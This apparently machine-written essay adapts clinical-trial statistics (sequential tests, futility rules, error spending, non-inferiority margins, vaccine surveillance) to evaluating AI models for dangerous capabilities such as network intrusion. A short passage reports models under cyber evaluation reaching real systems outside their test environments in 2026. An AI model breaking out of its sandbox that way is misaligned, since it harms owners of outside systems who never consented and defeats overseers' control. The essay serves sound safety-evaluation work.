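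Early results can be very misleading, which is one reason to require strong evidence before stopping a trial early. In MUSTT, a trial of treatment for irregular heartbeats, nine of the first twelve deaths or cardiac arrests occurred in the treated arm. The monitoring committee let the trial continue, and it eventually showed a significant benefit. In CAST, another trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, 19 deaths or cardiac arrests had occurred in one arm and three in the other at the first look. The committee did not yet know which arm was which, and decided to continue in either case. The arm with 19 turned out to be the one taking the drugs, and the committee stopped two of the three drugs the following year. A strict early boundary helps prevent stopping a trial like MUSTT too soon, but it can keep patients on a harmful treatment for longer, so Proschan and colleagues recommend a separate,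 less strict boundary for harm.

### Looks at unplanned times

The original versions of both boundaries require investigators to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. Committees can't always keep to that schedule, because members are unavailable or want to meet sooner when something worries them. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with error spending. Investigators decide in advance how much of the permitted false positive rate they can use by each point in the trial, then calculate the boundary at each look.

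Under the simplest spending rule, investigators spend the allowed false positive rate in proportion to the data collected. Suppose they test only for benefit and allow a false positive rate of 2.5%. If they first look when they have 20% of the data, they may spend a fifth of that rate, or 0.5%, and the boundary is 2.576. If they next look at 50%, they may have spent 1.25% in total, so they set the boundary at 2.377, which brings the chance of a false positive at either look up to 1.25%. At the end they spend what remains, and the boundary is 2.141.

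Other rules spend the same total at a different pace. Writing t for the share of data collected and α for the total permitted error, Lan and DeMets proposed one that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and another that resembles Pocock's:

| Spending rule | Error spent by t | Boundary at 20% | Boundary at 50% | Boundary at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like O'Brien–Fleming | 2 − 2Φ(z/√t) | 4.877 | 2.963 | 1.969 |
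| Proportional | αt | 2.576 | 2.377 | 2.141 |
| Like Pocock | α ln(1 + (e − 1)t) | 2.438 | 2.333 | 2.225 |

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. Designers can budget false negatives in the same way, a method called beta spending.

Strictly, error spending allows looks at unplanned times only if the results have not influenced the timing. A committee that sees a z-score close to the boundary may well decide to meet again sooner. Lan and DeMets tested this by doubling the number of remaining looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of the boundary, and the false positive rate hardly changed. Proschan and colleagues report that trying to cheat by choosing the worst possible times raised the false positive rate by no more than about a tenth of its value, for example from 2.5% to roughly 2.75%.

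Error spending could help evaluators whose deadline moves. If a developer brings its release forward, the evaluators can analyse the attempts they have against the boundary for that point. They still need a planned total, because t is the fraction of that total completed. Once they reach the total, they have spent all their permitted error, so they can't add another hundred attempts just because the result was disappointing.

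### What the mathematics assumes

Anderson and colleagues state the standard assumptions behind group-sequential boundaries. The z-scores at the different looks must together follow a normal distribution, with averages and correlations of a particular form. In practice this means that the treatment has one fixed effect throughout the trial, that each new batch of data is independent of the earlier ones, and that investigators know how much information they have at each look. Information is 1 divided by the variance of the estimated effect.

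A fixed effect is a reasonable assumption for a single configuration, as long as the configuration does not change during the evaluation. Evaluators should also keep the mix of tasks constant. If they run all the easy tasks first, the success rate will fall even though the model has not changed. Running the tasks in random order avoids this.

Attempts are independent only if each one starts afresh. They are not independent if the agent keeps notes from earlier attempts, or if someone forgets to reset the practice network after a partial break-in. Independence can also fail when evaluators combine several tasks. AISI learns less about the average success rate across all such tasks from ten attempts at each of 71 tasks than it would from one attempt at each of 710 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that Wald's error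 inequalities still hold for dependent observations, although the formulas for the average number of attempts do not. To use these inequalities, the evaluator would have to know how the attempts depend on one another and calculate the likelihood ratio accordingly.

Evaluators can tell what fraction of the planned information they have more easily than many trial investigators can. If they plan 200 attempts at one task and have finished 50, they know they have a quarter of it. In a trial that measures survival, information depends on the number of deaths, and investigators have to guess how many there will be by the end.

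The normal approximation is the assumption most likely to fail. It works well when there are many successes and failures, but a model with a 1% success rate averages one success per hundred attempts. The tabulated Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would then be unreliable, and evaluators should calculate exact probabilities for the number of successes instead. Wald's test doesn't need the approximation.

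None of these methods allows evaluators to change the elicitation method partway through a test. Suppose the simple prompt has failed 25 times when a colleague finishes the scaffold that succeeds 15% of the time. If the evaluators switch to the scaffold and keep the running total, six more failures will bring it to 31 and end the test. The scaffold has about a 38% chance of failing six times in a row, in which case the evaluators would report that the capability is absent even though they had a way to elicit it. The scaffold therefore needs a separate test, with the count starting from zero.

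## How a futility rule is calculated

With Wald's test, an evaluator stops when the results so far strongly favour one hypothesis. With many futility rules, investigators instead estimate how likely the trial is to succeed if they finish it, so they must make assumptions about patients they have not yet treated.

*On the Use of Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Clinical Trials* (Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen, 2005) uses the example of a trial of an antibody for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The designers planned for 1,700 patients, half of them on placebo. They expected 30% of the placebo patients to die within 28 days and hoped the antibody would reduce this to 23%. To succeed, the trial had to end with a death rate about 4.2 percentage points lower in the antibody arm, or roughly 36 fewer deaths among 850 patients.

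Suppose that halfway through, with 425 patients in each arm, the antibody arm has had six or seven fewer deaths than the control arm, a z-score of about 0.5. To succeed, the trial now needs about 29 fewer deaths in the antibody arm during the second half. If the antibody is as good as the designers hoped, it should prevent about 30, so the trial has roughly an even chance of success. If the antibody is only as good as the first half suggests, it should prevent another six or seven, and the trial will almost certainly fail.

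### Conditional and predictive power

Statisticians do this calculation with the B-value, B(t) = Z(t)√t, where t is the share of the planned information collected so far. The B-value is the running total behind O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and it is convenient because new data add to it. At the end of the trial t is 1, so the B-value equals the final z-score, and the trial succeeds if that score exceeds 1.96.

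Let h be the average final z-score if the treatment has the effect that the designers hoped for, known as the design effect. With a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5% and 90% power, close to the sepsis trial's 91%, h is 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24. The data still to come add h(1 − t) to the B-value on average, with a variance of 1 − t. Mao, in *Design of nonbinding futility analysis in clinical trials*, derives three measures from this. Here they are with half the data in and a z-score of 0.5, which makes the B-value 0.354:

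| Measure | Assumed effect in the remaining data | Formula | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power, design effect | The effect the designers hoped for | Φ((B + h(1 − t) − 1.96)/√(1 − t)) | 50.8% |
| Conditional power, current trend | The effect estimated so far | Φ((B/t − 1.96)/√(1 − t)) | 3.8% |
| Predictive power, flat prior | Uncertain, with only the data so far as a guide | Φ((B − 1.96t)/√(t(1 − t))) | 10.5% |

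An investigator could use the first figure to justify continuing and the second to justify stopping.

Both assumptions are questionable. If the design effect were real, the z-score at the halfway point would average 2.29 and be 0.5 or lower only 3.7% of the time. The first calculation leaves out this evidence against the design effect. The second uses a very rough estimate as if it were exact. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −64% to 107% of the design effect, so it still includes the design effect itself.

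Predictive power averages conditional power over all possible effects instead of assuming a single one, weighting each effect by how plausible it is given the data and a prior belief. A flat prior treats every effect as equally plausible at the start, which few doctors would accept. Suppose instead that the antibody either has the design effect or does nothing. Someone who was initially 90% sure that it worked would now put the trial's chance of success at 35%, while someone who was initially 10% sure would put it at 2%.

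Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, assume that the treatment has no effect in the remaining data. They mainly use this assumption to stop early for benefit, since a trial that would probably succeed even under it has little need for more patients. They applied the method retrospectively to the International Stroke Trial's comparison of aspirin with no aspirin, which had 19,397 participants. With a threshold of 95%, the investigators could have stopped at seven months, well before the end of the data. The same assumption would be far too pessimistic for a futility rule, because at the halfway point even a trial exactly on course for the design effect would have a calculated chance of success of only 32%.

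### Choosing a cut-off

Investigators stop the trial when the chosen measure falls below a cut-off, often between 5% and 20%. PACUTI, the trial of oral antibiotics, uses 5% for conditional power, and Mao uses 20% for predictive power in a worked example. Some designs increase the sample size when conditional power falls in an intermediate "promising zone".

A cut-off means little unless investigators also say which measure they are using. Here is the same 20% cut-off applied to each measure at a single halfway look, in a trial with 90% power before anyone adds the rule:

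| Measure | Stop if z-score is below | Stops a useless drug | Stops a drug with the design effect | Power with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power, design effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% | 89.9% |
| Predictive power, flat prior | 0.79 | 79% | 6.7% | 87.0% |
| Conditional power, current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9.2% | 85.3% |

The design-effect rule rarely stops a trial of a good drug, but it lets nearly two-thirds of trials of useless drugs continue. The current-trend rule stops most trials of useless drugs, but it also stops some trials that would have a 69% chance of success if the design effect were real. About half of the good-drug trials it stops would have succeeded.

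Investigators usually can't tell whether a trial stopped for futility would have succeeded, because it never produces its planned final result. Two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab were an exception, since one of them looked positive once more data came in after the futility decision.

Emerson and colleagues show collaborators how much these probabilities depend on the assumptions, and report that none of the groups they have worked with has asked for the probabilities again. They think the choice of measure matters less than how the resulting rule performs, because a boundary on one measure can be converted into a boundary on any other. They recommend comparing a rule's power with the average number of patients it requires. In the table, if the drug were useless, the current-trend rule would use 58% of the planned patients on average and the design-effect rule would use 82%. The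 designers can decide whether using fewer patients is worth losing 4.6 percentage points of power.

### Beta spending

Designers can also start from the false negatives they are willing to accept. In beta spending, they fix the total probability of missing the design effect, called β and usually 10% or 20%, and decide how much of it they may use by each look. At the first look, the boundary is the z-score that satisfies

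Φ(Z − h√t) = β(t)

where β(t) is the amount they may spend by then. At later looks they count only the trials that have not already stopped.

If β is 10% and investigators spend it in proportion to the data, they can spend 5% by the halfway point. The boundary is then 0.65, so a trial with a z-score of 0.5 stops. With the spending rule that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, they can spend only 2%, so the boundary is 0.24 and the same trial continues. These figures assume that the trial stays the same size, in which case the proportional rule would raise the total chance of a false negative to about 12%. The designers would need more patients to bring it back to 10%.

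Emerson and colleagues contrast conditional and predictive power with an approach that includes beta spending, in which investigators stop when they have enough evidence against the design effect, just as they stop for benefit when they have enough evidence against no effect. An investigator can correctly predict that a trial will fail without having grounds to say that the design effect is absent. For example, the sepsis trial could have finished with a death rate 4.17 points lower in the antibody arm and narrowly missed significance. The 95% interval would then have run from no benefit to an improvement of 8.4 points, which includes the 7 points the designers hoped for.

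### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility stop never produces a claim of benefit, so it can only lower the false positive rate, but it also lowers power somewhat. A single halfway look with the 20% current-trend rule reduces the false positive rate from 2.5% to about 2.1%.

In this example, designers could use the spare 0.4% by lowering the final critical value from 1.96 to about 1.86, which would make success easier and recover some of the lost power. The futility rule would then be binding: the stated false positive rate would hold only if the committee always obeyed the rule. If the committee always ignored it, the rate would rise to about 3.1%.

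With a non-binding rule, designers leave the critical value at 1.96, so the committee can continue past the boundary without raising the false positive rate above 2.5%. They can accept the loss of power or recruit more patients to make up for it. In Mao's example, a trial with 80% power has futility looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data and stops whenever predictive power is below 20%. The rule lowers power by 9.4 percentage points. If the treatment has no effect, the trial uses only 41% of its planned patients on average. Restoring power to 80% requires increasing the planned sample by 16%. The look at 25% is especially harsh, since it alone stops about one in eight trials of a drug that has the effect the trial was designed to detect.

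Regulators generally prefer non-binding rules. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American edition of the draft ICH guideline that Petavy and Rantell present, recommends that sponsors specify and justify their futility rules in advance but treat them as guidelines. The decision to stop usually doesn't follow from the rule alone, because a committee may also need to consider safety or other measures of benefit. If the rule were binding, a committee that overrode it, even for a good reason, would undermine the trial's statistics.

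The draft also tells sponsors to check that a trial with planned adaptations still has adequate power. It warns that investigators and patients who learn of a poor interim result may take it as reliable evidence that the treatment has no effect, so confidentiality is especially important when a committee continues a trial that has crossed a futility boundary.

ICH endorsed the E20 draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA announced its edition that September. Drug companies have praised the draft overall, but they object to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), the account of the June 2026 ICH Assembly by the Swiss drug regulator Swissmedic,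 lists only one guideline adopted as final, on good clinical practice. The consultation draft does not replace existing regional guidance.

### Effects that arrive late

All of these calculations assume that the effect is the same throughout the trial, but some treatments take time to work. In trials of cancer immunotherapy, for example, survival in the two arms may be similar for months before a benefit appears. An early analysis then includes mostly patients the drug has not yet had time to help.

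Suppose a drug has no effect in the first half of a trial's data and twice the design effect in the second half. Without a futility rule, the trial still has 90% power. But at the halfway look, the z-score averages zero, as it would for a useless drug. The current-trend rule stops 83% of such trials, which cuts power to about 17%. Even the more lenient design-effect rule cuts it to about 63%.

More patients at the same stage of treatment would not solve this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the early effect. The share of information, t, doesn't show how long patients have been in treatment. A survival trial can reach half the planned number of deaths while many patients have only just begun treatment. Investigators can delay the first look, require a minimum period of follow-up, or use a test that gives more weight to later deaths, but each requires some idea of how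 long the treatment's effect will be delayed. The draft of E20 notes a related problem with adaptive designs in general, which may be unsuitable if patients join quickly and the outcome takes a long time to measure, because most patients will have joined before investigators can adapt the trial.

Capability evaluations can have a similar delay. Suppose a model needs about six million tokens to map the practice network before it can break in, and evaluators allow ten million per attempt. If they run a hundred attempts in parallel and check the results when each has used five million, they will see no successes even if most attempts would eventually work. They should finish fifty attempts before checking, so that the interim data come from complete attempts. But if the budget is only five million tokens per attempt, every complete attempt will fail, and no futility calculation based on them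 can show what a larger budget would achieve.

### What the calculation needs in elicitation

To calculate the chance that further work will reveal a capability, evaluators need a probability model for future results. They have one when the further work is more attempts with the same configuration. Suppose they plan a hundred independent attempts on the practice network and will report the capability as present if at least five succeed. They would miss the capability 2.4% of the time if the true success rate were the dangerous 10% per attempt, and wrongly report it as present 0.3% of the time if the rate were the negligible 1%.

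The first fifty attempts all fail, so the evaluators need at least five successes in the remaining fifty. If the true success rate is the dangerous 10%, the chance of this is 57%. If they assume the observed rate of zero will continue, the chance is zero. With a flat prior on the success rate, it is 2.7%. Like the sepsis investigators, the evaluators must choose between assumptions, but they can calculate what each one implies. They can also check the whole design by calculating how often it would miss a success rate of 10%.

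No agreed model exists for estimating whether an untried method will work. The simplest approach would treat each method like an attempt. Suppose five methods have failed. If the evaluators start with a flat prior on the share of methods that work, a sixth has about a 14% chance of working. If they start by expecting 10% of methods to work, and give that expectation as much weight as one observation, the chance is about 1.7%. With a 5% cut-off, they would continue in the first case and stop in the second, despite having seen the same five failures. An evaluation rarely includes enough different methods to outweigh a vague prior, as fifty attempts can.

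The calculation assumes that the sixth method resembles the first five, as the next patient in a trial resembles the earlier ones. This assumption is the main difficulty, and testing more methods would not remove it. The sixth method is less likely to work if evaluators tried their best ideas first, and more likely to work if they learned from the failures. Evaluators also cannot draw a random sample of methods that nobody has invented yet.

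## What each error costs when the effect sought is a danger

So far the evaluator testing a model on the practice network has allowed herself a 5% chance of each error, as if a false alarm and a missed capability were equally bad. Designers of drug trials usually limit the chance of a false positive to 2.5% or 5% but accept a 10% to 20% chance of missing a useful drug, which follows from the 80% or 90% power that *Clinical Trial Simulation* describes as common. The risk that a futility rule will stop a trial of a useful drug counts toward this larger allowance.

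These figures are partly conventional. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the 5% false positive rate as an arbitrary choice with a long tradition. In principle, the rate should depend on the consequences of wrongly declaring a treatment effective.

A missed useful drug is easy to overlook, because investigators rarely test a drug again after it fails. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, simulated 100 treatments, 25 of which worked. Each entered a smaller phase II trial and, if it passed, a large phase III trial of the kind regulators rely on. With 50% power in phase II and 90% in phase III, the trials rejected about 15 of the 25 useful treatments. Raising phase II power to 80% reduced that to about nine. The most profitable combination was 95% power and a 20% false positive rate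 in phase II, because phase III rejected nearly all the useless treatments that passed phase II. The case for more power was weaker when only 10% of the treatments worked.

### The errors change places

In a test for a dangerous capability, the second error may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. The table matches the possible outcomes of a drug trial with their counterparts in elicitation.

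| Truth and finding | In a drug trial | Who bears the cost | In elicitation | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, reported present | Patients get a useful drug | The sponsor, for the trial | The developer strengthens its safeguards | The developer, and users who lose some access |
| Absent, reported present | False positive: patients take a useless drug | Patients and whoever pays for their care | False alarm: the developer delays or restricts the model needlessly | The developer and would-be users |
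| Present, reported absent | False negative: a useful drug disappears | Future patients and the sponsor | Missed capability: the developer releases the model without the safeguards | Victims of misuse |
| Absent, reported absent | The sponsor drops a useless drug | The sponsor, for the trial | The developer releases the model as planned | The developer, for the testing |

Missing a capability is often the more harmful error. It can injure people who had no part in the decision, and a developer that has already published the model can't undo it. A developer also has less reason than a drug company to keep going. A drug company that gives up on a good drug too soon loses its own investment, while a developer that gives up on elicitation too soon gets to release its model.

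Phase II futility trials in medicine already reverse the usual errors. Investigators start from the hypothesis that a treatment is worth pursuing and drop it only if the data count against that, so a false positive means discarding a useful treatment. Designers often aim for a 10% chance of this error, since a lower rate would require too many patients. *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial* describes a design with a 9.2% chance of discarding a useful treatment and an 80.5% chance of recognising a futile one. Evaluators could likewise start from the hypothesis that a capability is present, and extra attempts usually cost them much less than extra patients cost a trial.

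### A stricter test on the practice network

Suppose the evaluator cuts her permitted rate of missed capabilities from 5% to 0.1% and keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. In Wald's sequential test, the lower boundary moves from ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, to ln(0.001/0.95), or −6.86. Each failure still lowers the log-likelihood ratio by about 0.095, so she needs 72 straight failures instead of 31 to report that the capability is absent. If the model succeeds once early on, she needs 97 failures instead of 56.

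If the true success rate is 1%, the stricter test takes about 93 attempts on average, compared with about 39 for the earlier test. If the true rate is 10%, it takes only two or three more attempts than the earlier test, because nearly all such tests end at the upper boundary. The missed-capability rate falls fiftyfold, while the required run of failures slightly more than doubles. Each further tenfold cut in the missed-capability rate would add about 24 failures to that run. This protection takes little extra effort when the attempts are automated and the configuration is fixed.

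However, the strict test protects only against bad luck. The simple prompt succeeds about 1% of the time, so the strict test will report that the capability is absent about 98% of the time, much as the original test did. The calculation does not include the scaffold that succeeds 15% of the time. Suppose the capability is present, but there is a 10% chance that the evaluators' method is too weak to bring it out. The overall chance of missing it is then about 14.5% with the original test and 10.1% with the strict one. Even an infinitely strict test would leave it at about 10%.

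*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a real example of a weak method. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

### A vaccine trial designed to detect harm

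Medical investigators also look for dangers, and the trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq shows how they set the rules for that search. RotaShield, an earlier rotavirus vaccine, reached the US market in 1998. Studies before its release had not linked it to intussusception, a rare condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Later surveillance found about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and RotaShield left the market in October 1999.

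Merck was already developing RotaTeq and needed to check it for the same danger before release. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the resulting trial, REST, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. One committee confirmed each suspected case of intussusception without knowing which the infant had received. The monitoring board then learned the infant's group, plotted the case on a chart and advised whether to continue the trial.

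The board could recommend stopping for harm at any time if the vaccinated infants had significantly more cases than the placebo group. It applied this rule to cases within 42 days of a dose and to cases within seven days. Under the 42-day rule, six cases among vaccinated infants and none in the placebo group would have been enough to recommend stopping. The designers did not correct for repeated looks at the data because they preferred a higher risk of a false alarm to a delay in detecting real harm.

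Merck had to meet a much more demanding standard to claim that the vaccine was acceptably safe. It needed at least 60,000 infants with complete follow-up, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk could not exceed 10. If the results fell short, the trial would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000. The limit of 10 was stricter than it looks, because the designers expected only about eight cases, and with eight the trial could succeed only if no more than four were in the vaccine group.

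In simulations, this design wrongly stopped a safe vaccine 6% of the time. It stopped a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which estimate of that pattern the designers used.

The data from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the final criterion, so the trial enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group. After adjustment for the sequential design, the relative risk was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4), and this result met the criterion.

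The vaccine turned out to carry a small risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), which covered more than 500,000 first doses, estimates about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received one. At that rate, REST's 34,035 vaccinated infants would have had about half an extra case. The trial could detect a risk as large as RotaShield's but not one this small.

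Evaluators could copy the way REST combined its two rules. They could issue a warning after a few successes at any point, but report that a capability is absent only after a minimum number of attempts. They could also require a minimum number of elicitation methods, which has no equivalent in REST.

### Monitoring a vaccine in use

After a vaccine's release, investigators can keep watching for harm with a variant of Wald's test. Nobody knows in advance how much a new vaccine might raise a risk, so instead of one exact alternative, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for the log-likelihood ratio when investigators have observed c cases and expected μ:

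LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

The formula applies when the observed number of cases, c, is greater than the expected number, μ. Otherwise the ratio counts as zero. Investigators declare a signal if the ratio reaches a critical value. They stop without a signal if the expected number of cases reaches a preset limit, T, first. With T set at 20 and a 5% false positive rate, the critical value is 3.63. Seven cases would then be a signal if two were expected, and so would 20 if ten were expected.

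Under the basic rule, a single case can trigger a signal if it comes very early. Kulldorff and Silva consider it reasonable to require a minimum of three to six cases before a signal. With the same limit of 20, requiring three cases lowers the critical value to 3.29, so the test can no longer react to one or two cases but reacts more easily to a moderate number later. If the vaccine doubles the risk, this raises the test's power from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait for a signal.

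The limit T determines how much reassurance investigators can take from finding no signal. The basic test misses a 50% increase in risk 55% of the time with a limit of 20, but 2.2% of the time with a limit of 100.

Kulldorff and Silva note that trial designers care about the final sample size because patients are expensive to recruit. In surveillance, running for a few more months is cheap, but speed matters more because the public remains exposed until a danger is detected. Evaluators testing a model before release can also extend their study cheaply, and they have less need for speed because the public isn't using the model yet. They therefore have good reason to make extra attempts to increase statistical power.

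RotaTeq went through this kind of monitoring. *Real-time surveillance to assess risk of intussusception and other adverse events* (2010) compared observed and expected cases every week for two years in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health records. After 207,621 doses, there had been five suspected cases, compared with 6.75 expected, and the monitoring had found no signal. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, a larger study in 2012 could reliably rule out an extra risk of one case per 65,287 first doses, but not a lower risk. The later estimate of 1.5 per 100,000, or about one per 67,000, is just below that limit.

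Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied MaxSPRT month by month to past records of more than 43 million people. They stopped monitoring an outcome when it produced a signal, when the number of events reached the number expected without any extra risk, or when the study period ended. The test produced signals for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and for severe allergic reactions before regulators had acted on either. It produced none for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition they included because vaccines should not affect it. Evaluators could similarly test a model far too weak to have the capability, to see how often their tests raise false alarms.

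### What false alarms cost

Vaccine surveillance can tolerate some false alarms because a signal usually leads to an investigation before anyone withdraws the vaccine. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following up with a large study that can better account for other differences between the groups. AI evaluators can check an apparent success more easily than researchers can check a vaccine signal, by reading the transcript for leaked answers or cheating and by repeating the attempt. They have no comparable way to check a failure, since a better method might have succeeded.

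Some false alarms will get past these checks, particularly if a test task is easier than the real activity it stands for. If a false alarm delays a model's release, users go without its help, including defenders who might have used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. A developer that sees many false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the dangerous 10% rate and the negligible 1% rate equally likely. Reporting absence at the original boundary, a likelihood ratio of 1/19, makes sense only if she considers a missed capability at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict boundary of 1/950 raises that limit to 950. But if she had started out 99% sure that the capability was absent, 24 straight failures would justify reporting absence even if she considered a miss 950 times as bad. A very serious error therefore doesn't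 always call for a very long test, although people who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about the initial 99%.

### When the evaluation itself does harm

Elicitation can also harm people directly. In 2026, models under cyber evaluation reached real systems outside the tests, and Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations for a time. The suspension resembles stopping a trial for harm, where investigators may still want an answer but have to protect people from the study itself. Unlike trial participants, however, the owners of outside systems have not consented to any risk.

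A rule for this kind of harm needs little statistics. Evaluators could stop all attempts the first time a model contacts a system outside the test environment, and resume once they have found and closed the gap that allowed the contact. As in REST, someone would have to examine each event as it happened, because a check after every fifty attempts could come too late.

Harm during elicitation may also help show whether a model has the capability being tested. When a drug injures a patient, the injury usually doesn't show whether the drug treats the disease. But a model that breaks into a real network during a hacking test has shown some ability to hack, so evaluators should count the incident as evidence of the capability. If they stop for safety before the model has shown the capability, they should report the result as inconclusive, because stopping for that reason doesn't suggest that further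 elicitation would have failed.

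## Showing that a capability is absent

Investigators can also finish a trial as planned and still not know whether the treatment works. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the control arm and 17 of 100 die on a new drug. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points more deaths on the drug to about 14 points fewer. The drug might be harmful, or it might prevent more than half of the deaths. A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, and showing absence requires a different trial design.

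### Reversing the null hypothesis

If investigators could claim absence whenever they failed to find a difference, the easiest way to do so would be to run a small, careless trial. A non-inferiority trial reverses the null hypothesis, which removes the incentive to run a small trial, though not necessarily a careless one.

PACUTI, the trial of oral antibiotics, is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Suppose the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and doctors would accept a more convenient drug if its cure rate is less than 10 points lower, a limit called the margin. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by 10 points or more, and investigators reject it only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss that large. With too few patients, the interval is too wide to exclude it, so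 investigators can't claim non-inferiority.

Equivalence trials have a margin on each side. A generic drug, for example, should deliver about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. Investigators must reject two null hypotheses, one that the ratio of the generic's amount to the original's is 80% or lower and another that it is 125% or higher. This procedure is called two one-sided tests. Each test can use the full 5% error rate because the two hypotheses can't both be true. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%.

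Evaluators need only a one-sided test to show that a capability is absent. On the practice network, their null hypothesis is that the model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts, and they report the capability as absent if the upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is below 10%.

### How regulators have margins justified

Under E10, the ICH's 2000 guideline on control groups, a non-inferiority margin can't exceed the smallest effect the standard drug would reliably have over a placebo. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials separates this limit, called M1, from M2, a usually smaller margin that reflects how much of the benefit doctors are willing to lose.

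Suppose earlier trials found that the standard drug prevented 10 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo, with a 95% interval from 6 to 14. M1 is 6, because a new drug that prevented 6 fewer deaths than the standard one might be no better than a placebo. If doctors insist on keeping at least half of that benefit of 6, M2 is 3.

The calculation assumes that the standard drug still works as well as it did in the old trials, which may be false if bacteria have become resistant or ordinary care has improved. Small losses can also add up. If each new drug is 3 points worse than the last and then becomes the standard, three generations lose 9 points, more than the benefit investigators could rely on. Standards could weaken in a similar way across the AI industry, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors.

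Regulators can also set a margin for harm. In 2007 a pooled analysis of trials found 43% higher odds of a heart attack among people taking rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug. The FDA responded in December 2008 with a rule for new diabetes drugs, based on the 95% interval for the relative risk of major cardiovascular events:

| Upper limit of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more safety data before approval |
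| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company generally has to run a further trial to show that the limit is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, investigators need about 122 events for a 90% chance of excluding a relative risk of 1.8, and about 611 to exclude 1.3. Both limits are far tighter than the limit of 10 in REST, the rotavirus vaccine trial, and require many more events.

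The trials that followed did not find that the new drugs increased the risk of major cardiovascular events. Some found a benefit, including a 2015 trial in which patients on empagliflozin had 14% fewer events. But a margin protects only against the harm that investigators chose to measure. The main outcome did not include hospital admissions for heart failure, which were more common among patients on another drug, saxagliptin. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule and proposed asking for broader safety data instead, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug.

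A developer could borrow the two-stage structure, with a loose limit for a restricted release and a tighter one for general release. This would work only while the developer could still withdraw the model.

### Counting failures

If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which that chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

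| Clean failures, no successes | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

To be 95% sure, evaluators need 29 straight failures to exclude a success rate of 10%, and 299 to exclude 1%. If one attempt succeeds, they need 46 and 473 attempts in total. To be 99.9% sure, they need 66 straight failures to exclude 10% and 688 to exclude 1%. Evaluators have to either fix these totals in advance or plan to stop once the confidence interval for the success rate is narrow enough. If they stop based on the interval's width, they can still report absence only if its upper end is below the margin.

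The failures also count only if the tools worked and the model really attempted the task. If it refused in nine of the 29 attempts, the other 20 failures exclude only success rates above about 14%. Even 299 valid failures put no limit on the success rate with another prompt, scaffold or token budget.

### Whether the study could have found the effect

Careless work is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. If patients forget their pills or were misdiagnosed, a good drug and a poor one will produce similar results, and the poor one may pass. E10 therefore requires assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

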